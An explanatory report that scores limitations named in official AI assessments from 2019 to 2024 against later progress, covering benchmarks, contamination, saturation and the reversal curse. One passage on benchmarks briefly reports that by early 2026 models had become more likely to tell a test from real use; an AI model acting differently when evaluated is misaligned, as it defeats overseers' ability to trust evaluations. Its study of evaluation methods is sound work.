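# Which limitations named in official AI assessments persisted: a scoring of reports from 2019 to 2024

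## Language models and the official reports that assessed them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Between 2019 and 2024, governments, parliaments, standards agencies and international panels published assessments of what these programs could do and what dangers they posed. Most of the assessments also described limitations, meaning tasks that the models failed at, succeeded at only occasionally, or had shown no sign of managing. Officials had these statements when they made decisions, but the models kept changing. By December 2026 the oldest assessments were seven years old and the newest about two, so it is possible to check which limitations persisted.

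OpenAI's GPT-2 was the most advanced language model in 2019. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described it as unable to write a coherent paragraph reliably and said it "could not always count to ten". The most capable models open to the public in December 2026 were all a few weeks old. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026), and Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its model solved two open problems in black hole physics before release and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

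### How developers build a model

Software first cuts text into *tokens*. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character, and developers measure both the length of a text and the price of using a model in tokens. The model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and a large model can have trillions of weights. Most leading models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Its attention mechanism determines which parts of the preceding text matter most for the next token.

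*Pre-training* comes first. In Bengio's example, the model gets the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and has to predict the 501st. Its predictions are random at first. After each one, the training software compares the prediction with the real word and shifts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. The first transformer trained on about two billion tokens, and by 2023 the largest training sets held more than three trillion. The resulting model predicts the next word of a random document much better than a person can, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

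Developing top models is expensive and becoming more so. The British paper put the full cost of developing one in 2023 at tens of millions of pounds. By February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition of the international report, computing alone cost about $500 million for a leading training run.

Developers don't program such a model with rules for translating French or adding up a column of figures. It acquires those abilities by learning to predict text, so people need assessments to find out what it can do. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a bigger model will predict text, because the error falls smoothly as computing power and data increase (researchers call these regularities scaling laws). But they cannot forecast which new tasks the bigger model will manage. An official in 2023 who wanted to know whether the next generation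 could do a specific task had no formula to use, and had to rely on the current models and people's opinions about them.

After pre-training alone, a model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. In *post-training*, developers make it useful by training it further on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards certain kinds of output to make them more likely. The reward sometimes comes from people who judge the answers and sometimes from a program that checks whether a sum is right or code runs. Checking by program takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute, but it works only for some tasks, most obviously in mathematics and coding. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 progress had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, and less from model size alone.

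### How people use one

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed until the developer's next update. The model then has two sources of information, which are whatever the weights encode and the text in its *context window*. That text includes the user's instructions, any attached documents and the conversation so far, and the size of the window, measured in tokens, limits how much the model can take into account at once. A firm's internal procedures are in neither source unless someone puts them there. The context window of Gemini 4 Neon holds one million tokens, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026), though filling a window of that size takes time and costs money.

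Users found early on that models did better at mathematics and logic when asked to work step by step. Developers then trained models to do this, producing the *reasoning model*, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrated the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. An ordinary model answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, compared each with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. The same approach, on a much larger scale, reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, came out in September 2024, after most of the 2019 to 2024 assessments had appeared, so those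 assessments described models that mostly answered without writing out intermediate steps.

A reasoning model also has no single level of ability, because its accuracy rises when it uses more computation on a question, at least in hard mathematics and science.

The other large change in how language models are used is the *agent*. A model by itself only returns text, but developers can connect it to ordinary software called a scaffold. The scaffold prompts the model for a plan, passes each step to a tool such as a web browser or a code runner, adds the result to the context window and prompts the model for the next step. The resulting agent can pursue a goal through a long series of actions with little human involvement. The UK government paper named AutoGPT as the best-known example in late 2023.

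This makes the phrase "AI cannot do X" ambiguous. Bengio distinguished the model, such as GPT-4, from the system around it, such as the ChatGPT app. A model may be bad at long division on its own but reliable with a calculator. The system can also restrict what the model does. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic put strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and gives Mythos only to organisations that apply for it, so ordinary customers cannot use everything the model can do.

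### Benchmark scores and deployment evidence

Most measurements of ability come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model gets the same questions, so a score from 2021 and a score from 2026 mean the same, or nearly the same, thing.

Benchmark scores are easy to misread. GPT-4 first scored 42.5% on MATH, a collection of mathematical problems, but other researchers later reached 84.3% using GPT-4. The first score measured GPT-4 together with one way of using it, and anyone who had quoted it as the limit of the model's mathematics would have been wrong by a factor of about two. A low score is therefore rather weak evidence that a model can't do something. The UK government paper warned that models might be more capable than evaluations indicated.

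High scores can also be unreliable. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, so that it recalls the answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination, and most developers neither track nor disclose it. Some answer keys contain mistakes. The human scores used for comparison can also rest on little evidence. Bengio noted that the "human performance" figure for ImageNet, a famous test of image recognition, came from a single graduate student. A newer problem is that, by early 2026, models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

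The most important gap is between benchmark tasks and the tasks people have. Work often comes with no clear goal, complete information or markable answer, all of which a benchmark question usually provides. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cited, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

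Assessors therefore need *deployment evidence*, meaning what people and organisations observe when they use a model for real work. Some studies suggest that software developers with AI assistants finish certain tasks 20–30% faster. Another found that AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex coding tasks, although they believed it was speeding them up. Both results could well be right, since the people and the tasks differed, but those differences make the evidence hard to combine. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is also a reason to be careful with testimonials.

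Deployment evidence also goes out of date quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra set new highs on professional and scientific benchmarks when it appeared in November 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers had a more mixed experience. They praised the model for spotting problems that others had missed, but said it also got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned assignments. In one case, days of trying to improve a coding project reportedly left it performing worse. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that the company had changed the models substantially in the last three or four days before launch and that some reviewers had probably missed the changes. If that is correct, part of the criticism concerned a version that the public never received. However, OpenAI has an interest in making this claim, and the reviews alone aren't enough to show whether it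 is true.

### Who wrote the assessments

The reports come from a few kinds of official bodies, which work differently. Parliamentary committees hear witnesses and report their conclusions. Standards agencies tend to circulate a draft, collect public comments and then revise it. Government departments write their own papers, often with outside reviewers. Eight experts commented on the 2023 British paper, a government department paper, and a notice at the front stated that the text represented neither the experts' views nor government policy.

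The international reports are the most elaborate. Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, and the interim version came out six months later, in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it. Seventy-five experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The panel commented on the scope and the full draft, but the writers had full discretion over the content. They summarised existing research and did no experiments for the report. They set criteria for what they would cite, such as whether the researchers had explained their methods, acknowledged weaknesses and dealt with objections in good faith. They accepted some work without peer review because the field was moving too fast to wait for it. They made no policy recommendations. By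 2026 the process involved more than 100 experts, along with reviewers from industry and civil society.

The need for agreement and the delay before publication both affect how much readers can rely on a limitation stated in these reports. Writers who need a large, divided group to agree tend to use words like "reliably" and "currently", and those words can decide whether a sentence later turns out to be true. The interim report prefaces its list of things AI cannot do with "most experts agree". The 2026 edition came out in February and covered evidence from before December 2025, which is fast for a document of its kind, but many of the studies in it had tested even older models.

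The assessments are also not fully independent of one another. Four of the eight reviewers of the 2023 British paper also worked on the interim international report, Bengio as chair and Paul Christiano, Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid as senior advisers. The British government supplied the secretariat for the interim report, and the introductions to both documents open with the same sentence. It would be a mistake to count a weakness named in both as two separate discoveries.

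### What officials do with a list of limitations

Much of the interim report's risk assessment depends on its list of things that AI cannot do. The report treated scams and fake images as present dangers, supported by good evidence. It treated several graver dangers as more distant, each time because AI seemed to lack a necessary ability. It cited no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. The few available studies on biological weapons did not clearly show that models helped an attacker more than the internet already did. The report also placed loss of control, in which society can no longer restrain AI systems even when they are plainly doing harm, in the future because of a "broad consensus" that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities.

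Other limitations increase risk. A model's confident falsehoods are a hazard for a doctor or a bank that relies on it, and the hazard shrinks as the model improves. An official therefore can't judge risk from the length of a list of failings alone, because some failings prevent harm and others cause it.

How long each limitation will last matters just as much. Bengio and colleagues wrote that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because rules that come too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive proof may leave people exposed. A stated inability is a good argument for waiting only as long as it stays true. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. In September 2026, 28 months after the interim report's statement about cyberattacks,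 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, as the first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety rules. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explained that the label means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

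## Collecting the limitations the reports named, 2019 to 2024

Checking which limitations persisted requires a list of them, and the method of compiling that list can determine the result. The assessments run to hundreds of pages, the bodies that issued them meant different things by "AI", and several assessments repeated one another.

### Which documents count

A document counts if it describes what AI systems can do and if a government, parliament, public agency or international body issued it between 2019 and 2024. Reports by expert panels also count when one of those bodies convened the panel. Drafts don't count, because a committee can still remove a sentence before publication.

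The claims come from six documents. The oldest is *A definition of AI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission. It is dated 18 December 2018, two weeks before the period begins. This report includes it because the group wrote it as a basis for its ethics guidelines and policy recommendations, and published a revised version in 2019. The quotations below are from the 2018 text, and some of the wording may differ in the revision.

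The next report is *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter in the March 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had created. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) is an exception to the rules, since no government commissioned it. AI100 is a Stanford University project that plans to convene a panel of researchers every five years for at least a century. The 2021 report qualifies as an independent report because the panel wrote partly for governments and the project's first report, in 2016, had influenced discussions on government advisory boards in several countries.

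The other three reports are the UK government's discussion paper of October 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), and Bengio's interim international report of May 2024. The Lords committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses, reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions, and looked three years ahead.

For the longest documents, the claims come from the summary and the capabilities chapter, the parts a busy official is most likely to read. Limitations that appear only in later chapters are missing.

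The table below also leaves out whole documents, including at least five obvious candidates from the period: Stanford's report on foundation models (2021, independent), Australia's rapid response report on generative AI (2023), the US Government Accountability Office's work of 2023, the UK AI Safety Institute's evaluation update of May 2024, and the generative AI profile that the US standards agency NIST published in July 2024. British officials wrote, commissioned or ran the secretariat for three of the six documents included, so the table relies heavily on one country's officials and the experts they consulted.

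### Telling a limitation from a risk or a harm

The UK discussion paper and the interim international report are mainly about risks, so a reader has to separate the limitations in them from the dangers. A risk is something bad that might happen, and a harm is something bad that already has. A limitation is a failure at something the model's users or developers want it to do. When a criminal uses a model to write a convincing phishing email, the email is a harm but not a limitation, because the model did the task well. When a model invents a citation for a student, the invention is a limitation, and it may also harm the student.

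Bias, leaks of private data and weak safeguards are less clearly limitations, because officials discuss them chiefly as sources of harm. The list includes them because developers are trying to prevent all three and haven't succeeded. Opacity is the hardest to classify, because if nobody can explain why a model gave an answer, the failure is arguably the researchers' rather than the model's. A more capable model would also not necessarily be easier to explain. The list includes opacity because four of the official bodies named it as a defect of the technology.

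Several kinds of sentence look like limitations but don't count:

- **Descriptions of design.** The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence noted that AI systems do not define their own goals. Nobody was asking them to.
- **Limits on forecasters.** The UK government said that people could not reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would have, which is a statement about people.
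- **Failures of earlier models.** GPT-2's trouble with counting to ten was five years old when Bengio mentioned it. Including it would add a success that everyone already knew about.
- **Other kinds of model.** Bengio also reported that AI-generated videos generally ran for less than a minute, but that concerns video generators.

A statement that nobody had shown AI to have an ability counts as a limitation, because officials relied on such statements. The interim report's sentence about sophisticated cybersecurity tasks is the main example.

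### The early documents were about AI in general

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, officials hardly discussed the limits of language models. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence never mentioned such models. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2, and the group's running example was a cleaning system that must determine from a photograph whether a floor is dirty. In its most relevant remark, an aside, the group wrote that understanding speech and language is hard for machines because they cannot rely on common sense reasoning "(at least not yet)". The group also called its description "a very crude oversimplification of the state of the art", so treating the aside as a considered finding would be unfair.

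NSCAI cited GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, as a success. It wrote that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose text was "almost indistinguishable from human prose". The limitations it named were those of machine learning as a whole. It said that even the most capable systems lacked commonsense reasoning, and a footnote added that they could amplify biases in their training data, were hard to interpret, did not transfer skills between tasks, and needed large amounts of labelled data.

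The table leaves out the commission's complaint, made in a footnote, about labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as photographs tagged "cat". Pre-training a language model doesn't require such labels, because the next word of the text serves as the answer. Scoring the footnote as a claim about language models would give the verdict "overcome", even though language models had already avoided the problem when the commission wrote.

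In a January 2021 draft of its report, NSCAI went further and explained that a system with common sense could make assumptions about the properties, purposes and intentions of people and objects, and so work out the likely consequences of an action. This is the closest any of the early documents came to a testable definition. NSCAI also described the breakthroughs needed for more general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". That forecast isn't in the table either, because it comes from a draft.

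AI100 paid more attention to language models. It credited them with supporting translation, speech recognition, writing aids and chatbots, and acknowledged that GPT-3 could produce text that was hard to tell from a person's. But the open problems in its summary again concerned AI in general. Machines had not made independent mathematical discoveries, and they needed to generalise better, detect and use cause and effect, and notice and follow social norms. The panel also expected AI to stay far behind human abilities unless it became more tightly connected to the physical world.

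These sentences were not written about language models, so verdicts from scoring them against language models deserve less weight than verdicts on sentences that were. The scoring is still worth doing because language models became the most capable general systems and a reader in 2021 would have expected the claims to cover them.

### What officials said about language models in 2023 and 2024

The UK government began its account of limitations with an unresolved argument over whether models reason or rely on memory and simple rules of thumb. It cited the ability of Google's PaLM model to explain new jokes as evidence of reasoning. As evidence against, it noted that models did worse on questions reworded to be unlike their training data. They also often solved hard problems with shortcuts that would fail on similar problems, and sometimes could not apply information from their training data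 in very basic ways. The government summed this up as an "uncertain ability to generalise", a weaker claim than that models could not generalise.

It then named three further weaknesses:

- **Hallucinations.** Models regularly gave plausible but wrong answers, and gave them with high confidence.
- **Coherence over extended durations.** Models were less reliable when a task needed long-term planning or a large number of steps in sequence, with writing a novel as the example. The government blamed this partly on short context windows and partly on a shortage of training examples of long tasks.
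- **Lack of detailed context.** Models were competent in general but did not know the particular company, project or body of code that a job involved.

The report suggested possible remedies for all three, from better fine-tuning to long-term memory, but none for generalisation. It did not predict how long any of the limitations would last. Some people thought they would permanently prevent AI from being used for certain applications, while recent progress had exceeded expert predictions in many areas and fallen short of them in others.

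In a passage on tools, outside the paper's section on limitations, the government said that agents struggled with most tasks because they got stuck in loops, could not correct themselves or failed at crucial steps. This is one of the paper's bluntest claims, and anyone who copied only the official list of weaknesses would miss it.

Four months later the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee named five failings in a single sentence: hallucination, bias, the leaking of private data, trouble with multi-step tasks, and opacity. It gave no examples or rates. It said some improvements in bias detection, memory, complex tasks, error correction and interpretability were "highly likely" within three years, which means by early 2027. The forecast doesn't cover the leaking of private data, and better bias detection would not necessarily reduce bias.

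Bengio's interim report presented limitations differently, in six pairs that each described what models could do and then where they fell short. It used this format because experts often disagreed about whether a model "had" a skill such as reasoning.

Models had learned a very wide range of facts from the public internet, but they missed subtle differences between facts and sometimes contradicted themselves. A model could therefore answer one question correctly and another incorrectly, even when both drew on the same knowledge.

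The interim report treated creativity and hallucination as results of the same ability. A model that can produce a new image or story can also produce a biography of somebody who never existed.

*Common sense and causality.* Models could work through fairly complex problems step by step and learn new patterns from examples in the prompt. But a correct answer did not show that the model had identified what caused what. The report also said that researchers disagreed over what "reasoning" and "common sense" mean, which makes this one of the harder pairs to test.

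*Formal reasoning and compositionality.* Compositional reasoning means solving a problem by solving its parts and combining the results, as in long multiplication. Claude 3, then one of the leading models, was approaching the performance of graduate-level experts on questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but theoretical work suggested that transformers could not solve arbitrary compositional problems. The report said it was unclear how much the theory mattered in practice.

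A system that combined a language model with information retrieval could match the pooled predictions of expert forecasters, but its ability to produce entirely new concepts appeared limited. These two findings have little to do with each other and seem to be paired mostly because of layout.

*Simulation and embodiment.* Researchers had used ChatGPT to run 25 characters in a virtual town, and the characters behaved somewhat like people. Connecting such models to a real robot's motors remained difficult.

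The interim report also made claims outside the pairs. It called AI reasoning "brittle". For example, a model whose training data states that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany may be unable to say who the ninth Chancellor was, though people who know the first fact can easily answer that question. The report also described a test in which researchers gave models a well-known phrase with a new ending, and larger models were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the familiar version. If that held generally, scaling up would have made some failures worse.

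### The claims and their wording

The table keeps each body's own words. Rows with the same name in the second column count as one claim, because the same evidence would bear on all of them. An asterisk marks a claim about AI or machine learning in general. Quotations from the UK government's web page follow the version updated in April 2025.

| Body and date | Claim | Wording | Expected to last, or remedy named? |
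| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, December 2018 | Common sense* | "cannot rely on common sense reasoning (at least not yet)" | "Not yet" implies a possible end |
| High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, December 2018 | Opacity* | "very opaque in terms of understanding how they make decisions" | No view |
| NSCAI, March 2021 | Common sense* | "lack what one might think of as 'commonsense reasoning'" | Research aim for the next decade |
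| NSCAI, March 2021 | Generalisation* | "lack generalization to other related problems" | Research aim for the next decade |
| NSCAI, March 2021 | Bias* | "unknowingly learning and amplifying biases in the training data" | No view |
| NSCAI, March 2021 | Opacity* | "opaque and difficult to interpret" | Research aim for the next decade |
| AI100, September 2021 (independent) | Mathematical discovery* | "making independent mathematical discoveries, have remained open" | Open challenge, no date |
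| AI100, September 2021 (independent) | Generalisation, causality, social norms* | "exhibiting greater generalizability, detecting and using causality, and noticing and exhibiting normativity" | Open challenges, no date |
| AI100, September 2021 (independent) | Human-level ability* | "likely remain very far from human abilities" | To last, without closer ties to the physical world |
| UK government, October 2023 | Generalisation | "an uncertain ability to generalise to new contexts" | Future uncertain, no remedy |
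| UK government, October 2023 | False statements | "regularly produce plausible yet incorrect answers" | Remedies named |
| UK government, October 2023 | Planning | "less reliable on tasks that require long-term planning" | Remedies named |
| UK government, October 2023 | Multi-step work | Less reliable at "a large number of sequential steps" | Remedies named |
| UK government, October 2023 | Multi-step work | Agents "often get stuck in loops and cannot self-correct" | Remedy named |
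| UK government, October 2023 | Length of context | "restricted context length" | Remedy named |
| UK government, October 2023 | Local knowledge | "generically competent, but lack this specific context" | Remedies named |
| House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, February 2024 | False statements, bias, data leaks, multi-step work | "continue to hallucinate, exhibit bias, regurgitate private data, struggle with multi-step tasks" | Some improvement "highly likely" in three years, except on data leaks |
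| House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, February 2024 | Opacity | "difficulties for interpreting black-box processes" | Some improvement "highly likely" in three years |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Inconsistency | "do not always generate self-consistent text" | No view |
| Bengio, May 2024 | False statements | "commonly generate non-existent citations, biographies, or facts" | Experts split on whether scaling would fix accuracy |
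| Bengio, May 2024 | False statements | Not capable of "reliably avoiding false statements" | Experts split on whether scaling would fix accuracy |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Causality | "may not have identified the underlying causal basis" | Experts split on whether scaling had helped |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Human-level reasoning | "falls short of human-level reasoning abilities" | "Currently" |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Compositional reasoning | "fundamental limitations in performing arbitrary compositional reasoning" | Tied to the transformer design |
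| Bengio, May 2024 | New ideas | Ability to form new concepts "appears to be limited" | No view |
| Bengio, May 2024 | New ideas | Not capable of "developing entirely novel complex ideas" | "Currently" |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Robots | "cannot yet effectively control physical robots or machines" | "Yet" implies a possible end |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Generalisation | "unable to cope with novel scenarios" | No view |
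| Bengio, May 2024 | Less-represented cultures | "struggle to adapt to cultures that are less represented" | No view |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Bias | "remains unsolved" | Partial remedies; full prevention "challenging" |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Opacity | "inscrutable, including to the model developers" | Research at an early stage |
| Bengio, May 2024 | Weak safeguards | "have not reliably prevented even overtly harmful" outputs | Partial remedies, no guarantees |
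| Bengio, May 2024 | Cyberattacks | "not yet any substantial evidence" | "Not yet" implies a possible end |

Hardly any of the reports predicted that a limitation would last. AI100 came closest, with a conditional statement. Most officials were describing the models available at the time, so if a limitation later disappeared, that usually doesn't mean they were wrong.

### How a list like this goes wrong

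The easiest mistake is to choose the claims that aged worst. A writer who wants to show that experts underestimate AI will remember the claim about mathematical discoveries and forget the one about self-contradiction, while a sceptic will do the reverse. Choosing the documents and chapters first, then taking every claim that fits the rules, including the dull ones, helps prevent this. It is only a partial remedy, because anyone compiling such a list in 2026 already knows how things turned out. Another person applying the same rules might well put bias or opacity on a separate list, which would change the totals.

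Hedges are also easy to lose in a hurried summary. The UK government called models "less reliable" at tasks that need long-term planning. If this is shortened to "AI cannot plan", a single successful plan would refute it. Other hedges make a claim almost impossible to refute. The claim that models do "not always" produce consistent text is true even if they contradict themselves only once in a thousand pages.

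The interim report makes the same claim with and without a hedge. In the body of the chapter, Bengio said that the ability to form entirely new concepts *appeared* to be limited. The box at the top of the same chapter lists "developing entirely novel complex ideas" among the things AI currently could not do. The introduction to the box warns that capabilities are hard to estimate, but people who quote a bullet point tend to leave that out. Both versions are in the table because they could deserve different verdicts.

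The last common error is to count repetition as confirmation. False statements take up four rows from three bodies, and local knowledge takes up one. A tally by row would give the first limitation four times the weight of the second because it was mentioned more often. That would exaggerate how much has persisted if models still make false statements, or how much progress there has been if they no longer do.

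Repetition also occurs within a single document. Bengio cited the same work for four statements: that models may rely on memorised patterns, that they arguably lack deep conceptual understanding, that their performance is uneven, and that their reasoning is brittle. It was the only source for three of them. If that work was mistaken, or had tested models that were already out of date, the four statements would together lose most of their support, so they are better treated as one finding described in four ways.

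Tracing sources across documents is harder because some of the same people contributed to more than one. The robotics researcher Hiroaki Kitano sat on the AI100 panel in 2021 and on the advisory panel for the interim report in 2024. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took its figures on computing power from the UK discussion paper, but supported its list of failings with six written submissions, including ones from Microsoft and Google. Its claims about hallucination and multi-step tasks are therefore at least partly independent of the government's. Microsoft and Google were selling the technology, and companies don't usually gain by exaggerating the faults of their own products, so their agreement is probably stronger evidence than another committee repeating the same research.

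## Rules for scoring a stated limitation

The table mixes different kinds of sentence. In some, officials wrote that models could not do something at all, in others that models did it unreliably, and a few are so loosely worded that almost any result would fit. Anyone who scored them by impression would probably confirm an opinion they already held. Every claim therefore goes through the same steps in the same order:

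1. **Fix the wording and the date.** The claim is the sentence in the table, hedges included, as of the month of publication.
2. **Choose a test that the report's authors would have accepted.** The best choice is a test they cited, and the next best is one of the same kind that existed at the time. A scorer who picks the test in 2026, with the results in view, can reach any verdict.
3. **Find the score then and now.** Both scores should come from the same test under the same rules, along with a note of how the testers used the model. GPT-4's score on MATH doubled without any change to the model.
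4. **Look for deployment evidence,** because a model can pass a test and still fail at ordinary work.
5. **Give two verdicts.** One is for the claim as worded. The other is for the underlying problem, the broader weakness that the wording pointed to.

### The four verdicts

- **Overcome.** The best leading models fail no more than 5% of the time, or no more often than skilled people do, and deployment evidence doesn't contradict the test.
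- **Narrowed.** The failure rate has at least halved since the report, or the failure now occurs only in harder cases than the report described.
- **Persisted.** The failure rate has fallen by less than half.
- **Unscorable.** No test exists that the authors would have accepted, or there are no results to compare.

The thresholds are arbitrary. A limitation counts as narrowed if its failure rate drops from 20% to 10%, but as persisted if the rate drops from 20% to 11%, though users wouldn't notice the difference. The acceptable error rate also depends on the task, since one mistake in twenty is fine in a quiz but alarming in prescriptions. The scoring sections give the numbers, so a reader who prefers a threshold of 1% can rescore the limitation.

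Percentages don't suit every claim. If officials wrote that AI could not do something, or that nobody had shown it doing so, one well-documented success refutes the claim as worded, even if models rarely repeat it. A single failure is enough to uphold a claim that AI does "not always" succeed. Both kinds of wording can lead to verdicts that are correct but almost useless, which is the main reason for scoring the underlying problem separately.

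### Measuring speed

Two limitations can both have narrowed, one of them much faster than the other. The error-halving time is the average time in which the failure rate on a fixed test fell by half. If the failure rate goes from e0 to e1 in t months, then

error-halving time = t ÷ log2(e0 ÷ e1)

The logarithm gives the number of halvings. Suppose the best model fails 40% of the questions on a test, and 24 months later the best model fails 5%. The failure rate halved three times, from 40% to 20% to 10% to 5%, so each halving took eight months on average.

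Scores on MMLU and MATH show why the formula uses failures instead of accuracy. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from exams in many subjects. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, GPT-3 scored 44% on it in September 2020, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 86.4%. The best score on MATH rose from about 7% in January 2021 to 50% in June 2022. Accuracy therefore rose sevenfold on MATH but only doubled on MMLU. Failures, however, fell from 93% to 50% on MATH, just under one halving in 17 months, and from 56% to 13.6% on MMLU, or two halvings in 30 months. The error-halving times are about 19 months for MATH and 15 for MMLU.

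The formula is very sensitive to small differences in score when a model fails almost everything. In 2021, forecasters with good track records predicted that the best MATH score would reach about 13% by June 2022. Counting from a score of 7% in January 2021, that implies an error-halving time of nearly 15 years. Starting from 8% would imply more than 17 years. An error-halving time that starts from a failure rate above 90% is therefore only a rough guide.

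The score also doesn't show why failures became less common. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" said that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models. Developers improved algorithms and enlarged models at the same time, so the fast progress that followed doesn't show whether that claim was wrong.

### When the measure misleads

A test is *saturated* when the top models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. The paper distinguishes saturation from *stagnation*, in which the top models' scores are equally close together but well below the ceiling, perhaps because the models share a weakness. A stagnated test is therefore evidence that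 a limitation persisted, while a saturated test, if it was valid, is evidence that models overcame it.

Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's statistical uncertainty to get R, then takes exp(−R²). The result is close to 1 when the gap could easily be noise. The formula treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that huge tests don't dominate. On an invented test with 10,000 questions and top scores from 95% to 94%, the index is 0.91, or "very high" saturation. If all 10,000 questions were counted, it would be almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues varied this setting, roughly four in five benchmarks changed category, though their ranking stayed much the same, so it seems safer to look at the scores than to rely on the label.

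Saturation is a particular danger here because officials cited tests already in use, which step 2 favours. If models reached the ceiling after ten months but the scorer measures at 24, the error-halving time comes out far too long, so the scorer should end the measurement period when the score first levels off. Mistakes in the answer key also distort the error-halving time much more near the ceiling. In the invented case of an error rate falling from 40% to 5%, suppose that the key is wrong for 4% of the questions and every model is marked wrong on them. Genuine failures then fell from 36% to 1% of questions, and the error-halving time is under five months instead of eight.

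Contamination lowers the failure rate without any gain in ability, so a limitation looks as if it eroded quickly. Bengio noted that developers had sometimes trained models on benchmark solutions by accident. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping the questions private, as a precaution, did little to delay saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to conclude much. Writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score holds is a better check.

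Researchers also replace tests that have become too easy. Once models fail only 5% of an old benchmark, someone publishes a harder one on which they fail 60%. Joining the two series would make models appear to get worse. Each error-halving time in this record therefore uses results from a single test, and results on the harder test count only towards scoring the underlying problem.

### A worked example: the ninth Chancellor

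As an example of brittle reasoning, Bengio wrote in May 2024 that a model trained on a sentence naming Olaf Scholz as the ninth Chancellor of Germany "will not automatically be able to answer" the reversed question of who the ninth Chancellor was.

The claim is about a model that has seen the fact in one order only, so a leading model's correct answer, "Olaf Scholz", is not enough to mark the claim as overcome. Plenty of web pages presumably give the office first and the name second, and the model could have learned the answer directly from them.

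The right test is the one in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), because Bengio's sentence is nearly identical to one in that paper, with Scholz in place of the cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova. To be sure that the facts were new to the models, the researchers invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of a film called "A Journey Through Time". They trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 phrasings. They also included a third group of facts in both orders, in case the model could learn the general pattern.

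When the question put the name and description in the same order as the training documents, GPT-3 gave the right description 50% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. In the opposite order it scored 0.0% and 0.1%, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did a smaller GPT-3 model trained on over ten times as many documents.

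In a second experiment, which used real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers built the list of pairs from GPT-4's own correct answers about parents, which favored the parent questions. GPT-4's training may also have made it less likely to discuss private individuals.

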